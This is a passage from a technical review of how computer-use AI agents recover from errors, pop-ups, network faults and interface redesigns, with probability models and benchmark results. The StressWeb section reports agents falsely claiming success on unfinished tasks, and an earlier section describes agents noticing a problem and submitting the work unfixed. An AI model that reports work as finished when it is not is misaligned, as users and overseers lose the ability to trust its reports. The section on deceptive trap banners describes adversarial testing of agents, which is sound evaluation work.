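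Researchers have recently revived the idea for language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that agents' runs, represented as points in a continuous space, drifted further from the training data as they went on. To counter this, it has the student model begin a task and the expert model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher turn by turn. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 29.8% of a set of software tasks, more than an earlier 32-billion-parameter agent. These are coding agents, so the size of the gain may not carry over to agents that work through a screen. Reinforcement learning also lets an agent learn from its own mistakes, but it usually gives only a score at the end of the run.

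### A chain with three states

A simple model shows how much recovery can matter. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that runs on the original OSWorld average about 30 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and can never recover would complete 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the 30-step tasks but only 0.98³¹⁸ ≈ 0.2% of the 318-step tasks.

Now suppose that a run can be on track, off track or ruined. One error in 20 is irreversible, so from an on-track state the run goes off track with probability 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 and is ruined with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. An off-track run has a 30% chance per step of getting back on track, and a ruined run stays ruined. Let aₙ and bₙ be the probabilities of being on track and off track after n steps. Then

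aₙ₊₁ = 0.98aₙ + 0.30bₙ

bₙ₊₁ = 0.019aₙ + 0.70bₙ

with a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0. The solution for aₙ is approximately

aₙ = 0.940 × 0.99906ⁿ + 0.060 × 0.681ⁿ.

If success means being on track at the end, the agent now completes 91% of the 30-step tasks and 70% of the 318-step tasks. Another 26% of the 318-step runs end up ruined. The remaining 4% are off track when the steps run out, but might have recovered with a few more.

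The next table shows success at 318 steps when one parameter becomes twice as good or twice as bad and the others stay the same.

| Parameter | Starting value | Twice as good | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 2% | 83% | 50% |
| Share of errors that are irreversible | 1 in 20 | 81% | 52% |
| Chance of recovery per step | 30% | 71% | 67% |

The error rate matters most, though only slightly more than the share of errors that are irreversible. Their product is the rate of irreversible errors, here one per thousand on-track steps. Small changes in the chance of recovery per step hardly matter when it is near 30%, but they matter a great deal near zero. Raising it from zero to 1% lifts the success rate from 0.2% to 30%, and at 5% the success rate reaches 57%. An agent that already recovers fairly well would therefore gain more from checking before it overwrites a file than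 from repairing ordinary misclicks faster.

XLANG Lab found that agents on *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, and treats this as a serious weakness. That number alone is weak evidence, because in the three-state chain an agent that handles its errors well is off track for only about 6% of its steps. XLANG Lab also saw agents notice a problem and then submit the work without fixing it, which is stronger evidence.

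*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar chain to records of real agent runs, with success and failure as final states. It treats the results as meaningful only if the chain passes checks of fit, especially a check that the next state depends only on the current one. The numbers in the chain above are invented, so it hasn't passed any such check.

### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a simpler model to real data. It came from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time. If t is the length of the task and h the 50% horizon, then

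P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Such an agent has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise.

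Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, because in the model, failing any subtask fails the whole task. The three-state chain is a counterexample, since its agent repairs most of its errors, yet after the first few steps its success rate also falls by a constant proportion per step. Recovery lengthens the half-life from 34 steps to about 740 but leaves the shape of the curve almost unchanged.

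### What later data show

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), which allows the hazard, or risk of failure per minute, to change during a task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably declines.

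But the same curve can arise when the hazard is constant within each task and differs between tasks. If half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the rest have a half-life of ten minutes, the agent completes 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour result would predict 22% at two hours. The hazard therefore seems to fall, but only because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at both lengths. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

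Real tasks differ in how reliably an agent completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and used repeated runs to look for one. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises, the task with the matching chance is less than twice as long. For the median frontier model in METR's newer data, that task was about 1.4 times as long.

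No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, all five frontier models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, three of five did, but none of ten did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, but a task's difficulty might grow faster than the time a person needs. The data therefore undermine the case for a falling hazard but don't settle whether the hazard rises.

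The uncertainty is greatest for very reliable agents. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's usual curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long.

### Time horizons for computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine benchmarks. As of March 2025, horizons for computer use on OSWorld and WebArena, a web benchmark, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR suggested that inaccurate clicking might explain part of the gap on OSWorld. The OSWorld estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores and took the slope of the curve from software tasks.

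Those figures are now out of date. Most OSWorld tasks take a person only a few minutes, and the best agents solve so many of the benchmark's tasks that it can no longer measure their 50% horizon. METR's software tasks are also becoming too easy for them. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis.

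The workflows on *OSWorld 2.0* are long enough, but the time a person needs predicts difficulty for agents less well there than on software tasks. Of the workflows that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, by XLANG Lab's somewhat arbitrary thresholds. A moving pop-up, for example, is easy for a person to close but hard for an agent that works from screenshots.

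### What the models leave out

The three-state chain and the half-life model both treat errors as independent, but one error can make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

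To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors those answers contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models still had the problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not, so the effect may be small in today's best agents. If the first error permanently doubled the error rate in the three-state chain, success at 318 steps would fall from 70% to a little over 50%.

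Steps also differ in difficulty. An average error rate of 2% over 30 steps could mean 29 clicks that never fail and one step that fails 60% of the time. Without recovery, the agent would then succeed in 40% of runs, compared with 55% if every step failed 2% of the time. Only improving the hard step would raise the success rate, and the average error rate doesn't identify that step.

Finally, the chain gives an agent the same chance of recovery however long it has been off track. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* that computer-use agents recover less often the more steps they have taken since their mistake. If the 30% chance of recovery shrank by a tenth with every step off track, success at 318 steps would be 56%. If it halved with every step, the agent would leave about half of its repairable errors unrepaired, and success would drop to about 3%.

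## Experiments with pop-ups, delays and other passing disturbances

Researchers measure how often agents get past pop-ups and slow pages by causing these disturbances on purpose and counting the failures. Most use a paired design, in which the agent does the same task with and without the disturbance.

Suppose the task is to save a letter as a Word file. In one condition the word processor behaves normally, and in the other an update prompt covers the Save button. The instruction, starting file, step limit and checking program are the same in both, so a difference in success rate should come from the update prompt. If the two conditions used different tasks, a lower score with the update prompt might only mean that those tasks were harder.

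The task has to remain possible despite the disturbance, which testers can check by having people do it. Testers also need several runs per condition, since agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next.

### Stored screenshots

The simplest experiments use recorded screens, so the agent doesn't operate anything. For *GUI-Robust*, volunteers used familiar websites and Windows programs while an automation tool recorded their screens and clicks. Of the 5,318 tasks, 200 contain one of seven anomalies: an action that has no effect, a login page, a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), an advertisement, a cookie notice, a page that is still loading or a lost connection.

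The agent sees one screenshot at a time and names its next action. A run counts as successful only if every action and every click position matches the recorded answer. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate interfaces, succeeded on 21.6% of the ordinary tasks and 4.7% of those with an anomaly. GPT-4o succeeded on 0.3% of the ordinary tasks and none of those with an anomaly.

These scores come from different tasks, 302 ordinary ones and 197 with an anomaly, so the gap between them doesn't measure the anomalies' effect. The scoring is also odd in places. When an advertisement covers the page, the reference answer is to report it to a human and then close it, so an agent that just closes it fails. But this is one of the few tests in which handing over to a human can be the right answer. For a login page, a captcha or a lost connection, the agent should report the problem and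 do nothing else.

Tests that use stored screenshots can't show what a wrong action leads to. On the Chinese website 58.com, UI-TARS reached a login page and chose to click the site's name, which on the real site would have kept returning it to the login page. The test just counted this as a wrong answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-GARA* that the agent gets the next correct screenshot even after a mistake, so it never has to recover on its own. They and several other groups therefore built live tests.

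### Forty-two disturbances and seven agents

RealGUINoise, by Wu and colleagues, has the widest range of disturbances among these tests. Its 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on phones, each have a clean and a disturbed version. For the web tasks, the researchers saved copies of pages from sites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon and added code that produces the disturbance. For the phone tasks, they altered the source code of five Android apps. They sorted the 42 types of disturbance by what each mainly affects:

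- what the agent sees (visual), such as a cookie banner or tiny text
- when information arrives (temporal), such as a delay or an incoming call
- how controls respond (behavioural)
- what the interface seems to mean (logical), such as a misleading label

The experiments covered seven agent frameworks. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six on GPT-5.5. These models are fairly recent, but most of the frameworks date from 2023 or 2024. Each agent had three runs per task in each condition, with at most ten steps per run. The score was pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded.

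Every agent did worse under disturbance. The relative loss in pass@3 ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. Self-Operating Computer scored highest of the web agents both without disturbance (85.6%) and with it (71.4%). The two phone agents each solved 40% of the 35 phone tasks without disturbance, but under disturbance Mobile-Agent-E still solved 25.7% (9 tasks) and AppAgent only 8.6% (3 tasks). This difference is probably real, but the exact percentages could easily change with another set of tasks.

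Timing disturbances caused the largest relative loss (35.3%), followed by logical (26.7%), behavioural (23.1%) and visual ones (16.0%). Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent can read the current screen correctly and still be wrong about how far the task has progressed. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking also depends on which disturbances they chose. Two of the timing disturbances, an incoming call and a notification at the top of the screen, caused a loss of 100%. Both occur only in the phone tasks, so these figures rest on very few cases.

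The harm from visual disturbances seems to depend on how an agent observes the screen and picks its target. OpenManus received no screenshots and lost 6.2%, presumably because it couldn't see most of the changes. Of the other six agents, the three that click on coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5%, while the three that first choose an element from the page's structure or from labels on the screenshot lost 20.0% to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways.

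They also scored safety, as the proportion of runs without an unsafe action or consequence. Claude Computer Use fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents, and AppAgent fell from 100% to 54.3%. Some of the disturbances are traps, such as a deceptive banner that leads to a page with the words "You are hijacked!", and reaching that page counts as unsafe. The clean version has no such page. The drops may therefore mainly reflect how often agents clicked on the traps, and they are weak evidence that an ordinary delay or cookie notice makes agents act less safely. The score also doesn't account for severity, so one misplaced click counts as much as a serious violation.

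### Ten steps, three attempts and a model as judge

Agents get ten steps per task, even when a disturbance makes extra steps necessary. In a pilot study, people completed all the sampled tasks within that limit despite the disturbances. But in one shopping task, an agent clicked a deceptive banner, tried searching the page's source code, returned to the page and entered the right search, then hit the limit. With 20 steps it might have succeeded, so part of the measured loss is due to a shortage of steps. The limit is also stricter for some agents than for others, because some frameworks allow several actions in one step.

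Pass@3 tends to make the losses look smaller, especially for good agents. If all tasks were equally hard, Self-Operating Computer's scores of 85.6% and 71.4% would correspond to success rates of about 48% and 34% in a single run, a relative loss of 28% instead of 16.6%. This is only an illustration, because tasks aren't equally hard, but disturbances will probably reduce an agent's success more than the published figures suggest when a user gives it only one attempt.

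GPT-5.5 also judged the runs. It agreed with human annotators on 94.4% of task outcomes and 97.2% of safety ratings, percentages that would fit a sample of only 36 runs. It was told to ignore the agent's own report and to count a navigation task as completed if the agent took the correct action at any point, even if the agent later became confused. The navigation rule is reasonable on saved copies of websites, where pressing "Place order" often produces an error, but it allows an agent to get full marks without recognizing that it has finished.

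### The Action Difference Rate

Wu and colleagues call their edit distance between disturbed and clean runs the Action Difference Rate. They treat each step as a unit made up of the relevant state of the screen before the action, the action itself and the state afterwards. The judge aligns the two runs and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N steps in the clean run, the rate is

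ADR = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose the clean run has five steps. An agent that closes a pop-up and then takes the same five steps has an ADR of 1/5 = 0.2. An agent that needs six extra steps to complete the task has an ADR of 1.2. If an agent takes the first two steps and gives up, three steps are missing and its ADR is 0.6. The agent that gave up therefore looks more stable than the one that completed the task with six extra steps. If an agent follows the clean route and stops early, its ADR cannot exceed 1, while a detour can raise the rate without limit.

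AppAgent had the lowest average ADR, 0.79, but also the lowest success rate under disturbance. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average ADR, 1.34, and the highest success rate. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low ADR as evidence of robustness.

Agents vary their routes even without disturbances, so interpreting the average ADR of 0.81 for pairs in which both runs succeeded requires the ADR between two clean runs of the same task. Wu and colleagues had three clean runs per task but don't report this comparison. They did check the arithmetic by making a known number of edits to recorded runs.

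Among successful pairs, the ADR was only 0.24 when the text had a heavy shadow and 1.60 when the close button was very small. A shadow gives an agent little reason to change its route, so ordinary variation may be around 0.24 or less. If so, most of the 0.81 comes from the disturbances. This is a rough guess, because the tasks used for the two disturbances may also have differed.

### Nine disturbances on the desktop

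In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine disturbances to every OSWorld task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B performed best of the nine existing models they tested. They then trained this model further and added a monitoring module called an onlooker. The table gives the share of tasks that the original model and the extended system solved.

| Disturbance | Original model | With training and onlooker |
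|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-up windows | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Login or identity check | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Application minimised | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| No network | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Stray mouse click | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% |

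The published average for the original model, 18.7%, includes the undisturbed condition. The average over the nine disturbances alone is 18.1%, a relative loss of about a quarter from the undisturbed condition. Pop-ups, login checks and changed resolution account for almost three quarters of that loss, while subtitles and marks had little effect.

In the runs that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the agent clicked on pop-ups even though the button it needed was fully visible. After a stray click opened a menu, it worked on the menu instead of the file it was creating. When an application suddenly disappeared from the screen, the agent treated this as a result of its own last action. When there was no network, it kept trying the same actions.

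The results for general-purpose models are weak evidence about robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4.2% of the undisturbed tasks, about half the score an agent would get by always choosing FAIL, so a disturbance could not lower its score by much. The same model does far better on OSWorld-Verified, so something in the set-up apparently lowered its score, perhaps the step limit, which Sun and colleagues give as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

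The onlooker is a second instance of the model. After each step, it compares the new screen with the previous one and writes a short description of what changed, including changes that the agent didn't cause. This helps because an agent that remembers only its own actions will tend to attribute every change to them. Before the task starts, the onlooker also checks the screen for known problems, which Sun and colleagues say include network failures and login screens. If it finds one, it reports the problem and asks for the environment to be set up again.

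That last feature makes the improvement on login checks hard to interpret. Some of these checks require a password that the agent doesn't have, so it can't complete the task, and the disturbance isn't strictly a passing one. If the test environment grants the request and removes the login screen, the higher score measures detection followed by a reset. A user would want the agent to detect and report the problem, but resetting an office computer wouldn't remove the login screen. The extra training also used 128 tasks from the same benchmark, so the system may have improved partly because it was familiar with it. The improvement on pop-ups, from 10.3% to 21.5%, is still much larger than the improvement without any disturbance.

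### Closing an interruption or working through it

For D-GARA, Chen and colleagues chose 152 tasks in eight widely used Android apps, including Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese map service Amap. A program monitors the text on the screen and, when certain words appear, opens a dialog such as a low-battery warning or a request for location access. If the agent grants location access, the phone opens the settings page, and if it refuses, the app closes. Another program checks after every action whether the screen shows that the agent has reached the goal, so detours don't count against it.

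Chen and colleagues mainly measure the robust success rate, the share of the tasks an agent solves without interruptions that it also solves with them. Readers can calculate from the reported percentages how many of the 152 tasks each model lost and gained when interruptions were added.

| Model | Solved without interruptions | Solved with interruptions | Lost | Gained | Robust success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
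| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 | 39.6% |

GPT-4o solved 22 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one. A battery warning hardly ever helps, so most of these gains must be due to chance, which will have caused a good part of the 35 losses too. If so, the robust success rate of 66.7% overstates GPT-4o's fragility. A net loss as large as its 13 tasks would arise by chance about one time in ten. Chance is very unlikely to explain AgentCPM-GUI's result of 55 losses and 5 gains. Running the tasks again without interruptions would have shown how many previously solved tasks each model fails even when nothing interrupts it.

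Most agents dismissed dialogs by pressing "Close", which is usually sensible but doesn't show whether they could handle an interruption they can't dismiss. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the only button was the more demanding one, such as "Install Now", so the agent had to complete the installation and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's robust success rate was 96.2% when it could close the dialog and 41.3% when it couldn't. For AgentCPM-GUI, the figures were 82.4% and 9.3%.

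These percentages imply different numbers of tasks in the two conditions (for Qwen, 25 of 26 against 26 of 63), so the tasks probably differed, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is so large that working through an interruption must be much harder for these two models than closing it. Both models are small and from 2025, and Chen and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the larger models.

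An agent can deal with an interruption and still fail to resume the task correctly. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o detected the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the term, apparently because its record of past actions showed that it had already typed it. The search box now contained a suggestion from the app, and the task failed.

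### Actions that silently fail

For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. This let them control every response from the sites but made the test somewhat less realistic. Eight models attempted 149 tasks in a clean version and six disturbed ones, with up to 100 steps. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. Computer science graduate students also did the tasks and passed every checkpoint in every version.

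| Condition | Checkpoints passed, average of eight models | Average steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | 7.0 |
| Cluttered or misleading page code | 50% | 7.0 |
| Distorted layout | 46% | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random | 46% | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 9.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31% | 7.8 |
| Double click needed, no notice | 26% | 7.7 |

The double-click rule lasts for the whole run, so it is more like a redesign than a passing disturbance. It did by far the most damage. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of checkpoints with a written notice and 28.9% without one, but the notice made almost no difference to GLM-4.6V.

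Random failures are the clearest test of recovery, because the agent only has to notice that nothing happened and try again. Bai and colleagues gave each action a 35% chance of failing. Someone who needs seven actions and repeats each one until it works will take 7/0.65 ≈ 10.8 on average, and people took 10.3. The models averaged between 49 and 80 steps even on sites without disturbances, which means many of them were already struggling there.

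Some of those steps were repetitions. The agent performed exactly the same action at least twice in a row in 58% of clean runs, 83% of runs with random failures, where repeating is often right, and 96% of runs under the double-click rule, where another single click achieves nothing. A count of repetitions alone can't separate a sensible retry from a loop, but the longest series, 92 identical actions, can hardly have been sensible retrying.

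Bai and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, in which agents stop too early, and name GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2 as examples. The evidence for this is weaker, because where these models' runs were shorter than on the clean sites, the average difference was at most three steps. The evidence is stronger for false completion, in which an agent reports success on a task it did not complete. An agent that treats a task as finished has no reason to retry or ask for help. Agents overstated their success even on the clean sites, and under the double-click rules they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

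### Lost connections and server errors

Network faults are easy to add to existing web benchmarks, because a tester doesn't have to change the websites. *WAREX* (2025), by Kara, Faisal and Nath, uses a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the site and can delay or replace what the site sends. It produces three kinds of fault:

- network errors, with a delay of ten seconds and an error page in place of the normal one
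- temporary server errors
- pages on which essential JavaScript, the code that makes a page interactive, has failed to load

For network and server errors, the agent is supposed to refresh the page and try again, as a person would.

The correct response is different in the other tests. In *GUI-Robust*, an agent that finds the network disconnected should report it to a human. In *AgentHijack*, the onlooker asks for a new set-up. Each response suits the fault the researchers had in mind, but an agent can't tell from one screenshot of an error page whether the connection will be back in ten seconds. A sensible agent would retry a few times and then report the problem. It would fail the exact-match scoring of *GUI-Robust*, and a test that counts success only if the page eventually loads would give it no credit for a good report.

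In Sun and colleagues' experiment, losing the network lowered UI-TARS's score only slightly, from 24.2% to 22.0%. But many OSWorld tasks involve only local files and don't need a connection, so the average over all tasks is weak evidence of how the agent copes when it does need one.

### From chosen disturbances to ordinary use

Paired experiments can show that a particular disturbance causes a particular agent to fail, and roughly how often, provided the tester repeats the runs. The results don't generalize well from one version of a disturbance to another. With pop-ups, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36% of its successes on Sun and colleagues' desktop tasks but only 17% of its checkpoints on Bai and colleagues' websites. The two studies used different pop-ups, tasks and scoring.

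To predict how an agent will do in ordinary use, one also needs to know how often each disturbance occurs. Let p₀ be the success rate without disturbances, pᵢ the rate with disturbance i, and qᵢ the share of real runs in which that disturbance appears. If at most one appears per run, then

success in use ≈ p₀ − Σ qᵢ(p₀ − pᵢ).

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the desktop, pop-ups would lower the success rate from 24.2% to 23.5% if they appeared in one run out of 20, and to 17.2% if they appeared in half of all runs. The experiments measure success rates with and without each disturbance, but not how often each disturbance occurs. An average over the nine disturbances weights them equally, as if they were equally common, and leaves out the runs in which nothing goes wrong.

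Some researchers have tried to make their mix of disturbances realistic. Chen and colleagues added a network interruption to 43% of their tasks and a battery or temperature warning to 28%, saying that people encounter these most often, but they cite no usage data. Bai and colleagues chose a 35% failure rate as a moderate level of stress, but people would soon stop using a real website on which a third of clicks did nothing. They also acknowledge that they applied only one disturbance at a time, whereas real pages often load slowly and show a cookie notice too.

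*GUI-Robust* comes closest to showing how often anomalies occur in ordinary use, because its recordings began with people doing what they normally do. Anomalies appear in 200 of its 5,318 tasks, or just under 4%. But the researchers assembled the tasks as a test set and don't present this share as an estimate of that frequency. The volunteers also used websites they knew, where they had probably already accepted cookies and logged in. An agent that starts every run in a fresh browser would see cookie notices and login prompts much more often.

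## Experiments with redesigned interfaces

A redesign persists, unlike a cookie notice, which the agent can close. If an update moves the Save command to another menu, the agent has to find it there in every later run. To measure how much such a change lowers the agent's performance, a tester needs at least two versions of the application with the same content. Live websites rarely provide these, because their content changes along with their design and the old version goes offline.

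### Three websites in six versions

For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Five versions imitate web designs from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is minimal. All six have the same articles and products, and the same 231 goals, such as counting the sound bars that cost less than $150. Any difference in an agent's score between versions should therefore be due to the interface.

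The versions differ in workflow and code as well as in appearance. The encyclopedia's 2001 version has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents in long articles. On the 2024 news site, a visitor has to click an icon before typing a search, and the 2025 shop shows pop-up advertisements. The average number of links, buttons and other controls on a shop page ranges from 4 to 35 across versions. Because these changes are combined, the experiment can't show which of them hurt performance. When Bai and colleagues tested different kinds of change separately, altered page code raised the share of runs in which the agent immediately repeated an action only from 58% to 62%, while semantic changes raised it to about 96%.

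People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every version. They first tried each goal on one version, and then used all six versions only for the harder goals and the ones they had failed. The scores are therefore identical partly because of the procedure, but they suggest that no version makes the goals harder for people.

The agents' results varied much more between versions. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, varied most. Working from screenshots with numbered boxes (Set-of-Marks), it solved 2.6% of tasks on the oldest version and 21.4% on the fourth, a gap of 18.8 points. The gap was 7.4 points when the same model read the HTML and 8.1 when it read the accessibility tree. Ishmam and Marino conclude that text observations are more robust, probably because a site's appearance changes more than its code.

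That conclusion may be too broad. Google's Gemma-3 12B had a gap of 7.4 points with numbered boxes and 7.2 with HTML, but only 2.6 with plain screenshots, though it solved just 9% of the tasks that last way. The numbered boxes may therefore be more of a problem than the images. RealGUINoise gives some support for this, since Wu and colleagues found that visual disturbances harmed agents that click on coordinates less than agents that first pick an element from a labelled screenshot or the page's structure.

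Each score comes from 103 test goals with three runs each. Even if all six versions were equally hard, chance would typically put the best and worst scores up to 6 points apart. The gaps with text may therefore be mostly noise, but the gap of 18.8 points is far too large for that.

### Training on a single version

Developers often train small models on recorded runs to improve their performance on a particular site. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, which reads the accessibility tree, this way and varied which versions the recordings came from. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent then solved on each version.

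| Training data | Version 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The agent trained on version 1 scored lower the more the design differed from that version, and its robustness ratio on version 5 was 0.42. Training raised its score on version 1 by only one point but halved its score on version 5. The differences in score between neighbouring versions are small enough to be due to chance, and a Llama model trained the same way did about as well on version 4 as on version 1. But all three models trained on version 1 did worst on version 5.

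The agent trained on five versions solved 29.7% of tasks on the sixth, which it had never seen, compared with 23.0% before training. It also had about five times as many training examples as the agents trained on one version, so variety may not fully explain its score. Training on one version after another didn't work well. When the researchers trained a model on version 6 and then on version 1, its score on version 6 dropped.

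### Plans that outlast a redesign

A recorded run goes out of date because it consists of clicks on particular elements. A plan such as "search for the article, then check its publication date" can still work after the search box has moved. Ishmam and Marino used this to produce training data for every version:

1. Language models receive a goal with its correct answer and draft a plan.
2. A person corrects the plan and adds checkpoints while using one version of the site. The plan must not mention anything specific to that version.
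3. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, follows the plan on each of the six versions.
4. An evaluator discards the runs that fail. It kept 757 of 768.
5. The small student model learns to reproduce the teacher's full response at every step, which includes its reasoning, plan, notes to itself and action.

In a trial with 20 goals, correcting a plan took a person 27 seconds on average, while recording demonstrations the usual way took almost two minutes per goal. In the last step, the student learns the teacher's full response, rather than only the actions as in ordinary imitation. The training minimises the average of −log π(y | h), where h is the history of the run so far and y is the teacher's full response.

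With this method, Qwen-3 4B improved from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.7% to 27.0%. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before it acts fell slightly, from 28.8% to 27.4%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the extra text the student learns to write. When Qwen-3 4B learned only the actions from the same six versions, it solved 18.5% of the tasks, fewer than without training. With reasoning added, it solved 27.4%. The full method didn't make the agent's results more even across versions. The gap between the versions where it did best and worst was 4.5 points before training and 5.8 after.

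The 37.7% score is for new goals on versions included in training. On version 6, the agent scored 38.5% when its training included that version and 29.7% when it didn't. After a real redesign, the lower figure is the better estimate of the agent's performance until someone runs the teacher on the new site.

### A bound on the loss after a redesign

Ishmam and Marino also give a short theoretical account of why more versions should help. Suppose a developer trains on k versions, drawn at random from all the designs a site might have, with M examples from each. Let L be the expected imitation loss on a fresh version and L̂ the average loss on the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

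L ≤ L̂ + B√(c / 2kM) + B√(c / 2k), where c = log(4|Θ|/δ).

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Θ is the set of policies the training could produce. A developer who records more examples from the same version shrinks only the middle term. The last term shrinks only as the number of versions grows.

A second result bounds the loss on a particular new version u. For any training version v, the loss on u is at most the loss on v plus the discrepancy between u and v, which is the largest difference in loss between the two versions for any policy in Θ. The closest training version therefore gives the tightest bound. The result is consistent with the decline from version 1 to version 5 in the table if the discrepancy grows as the designs become less alike.

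The bounds explain the direction of the effect but can't predict its size. For a model with four billion 16-bit parameters and five versions, the last term is more than 60,000 times B, although no loss can exceed B. Real redesigns also build on one another, so they aren't the random draws that the bounds assume. And the bounds limit how badly the student imitates the teacher, not how often it fails to complete a task.

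### Evidence on stronger models

Ishmam and Marino tested only open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and people solved several times as many tasks as these agents. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a frontier model would perform. In a small trial without human corrections to the plans, GPT-5 scored 60–70% across versions, but, as the teacher, it was also given the expected answers.

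The closest thing to a test of a frontier model on redesigned interfaces uses real updates to nine Android apps. In *REBASE*, Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026) paired the version of each app that AndroidWorld uses with the next release that changed the accessibility tree along a recorded path. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97.5% of the tasks on the new releases. They didn't run it on the old ones, but its success rate there couldn't have exceeded 100%, so the updates lowered its average by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that a strong model can handle ordinary updates to fairly simple apps, though a complete redesign would be a harder test.

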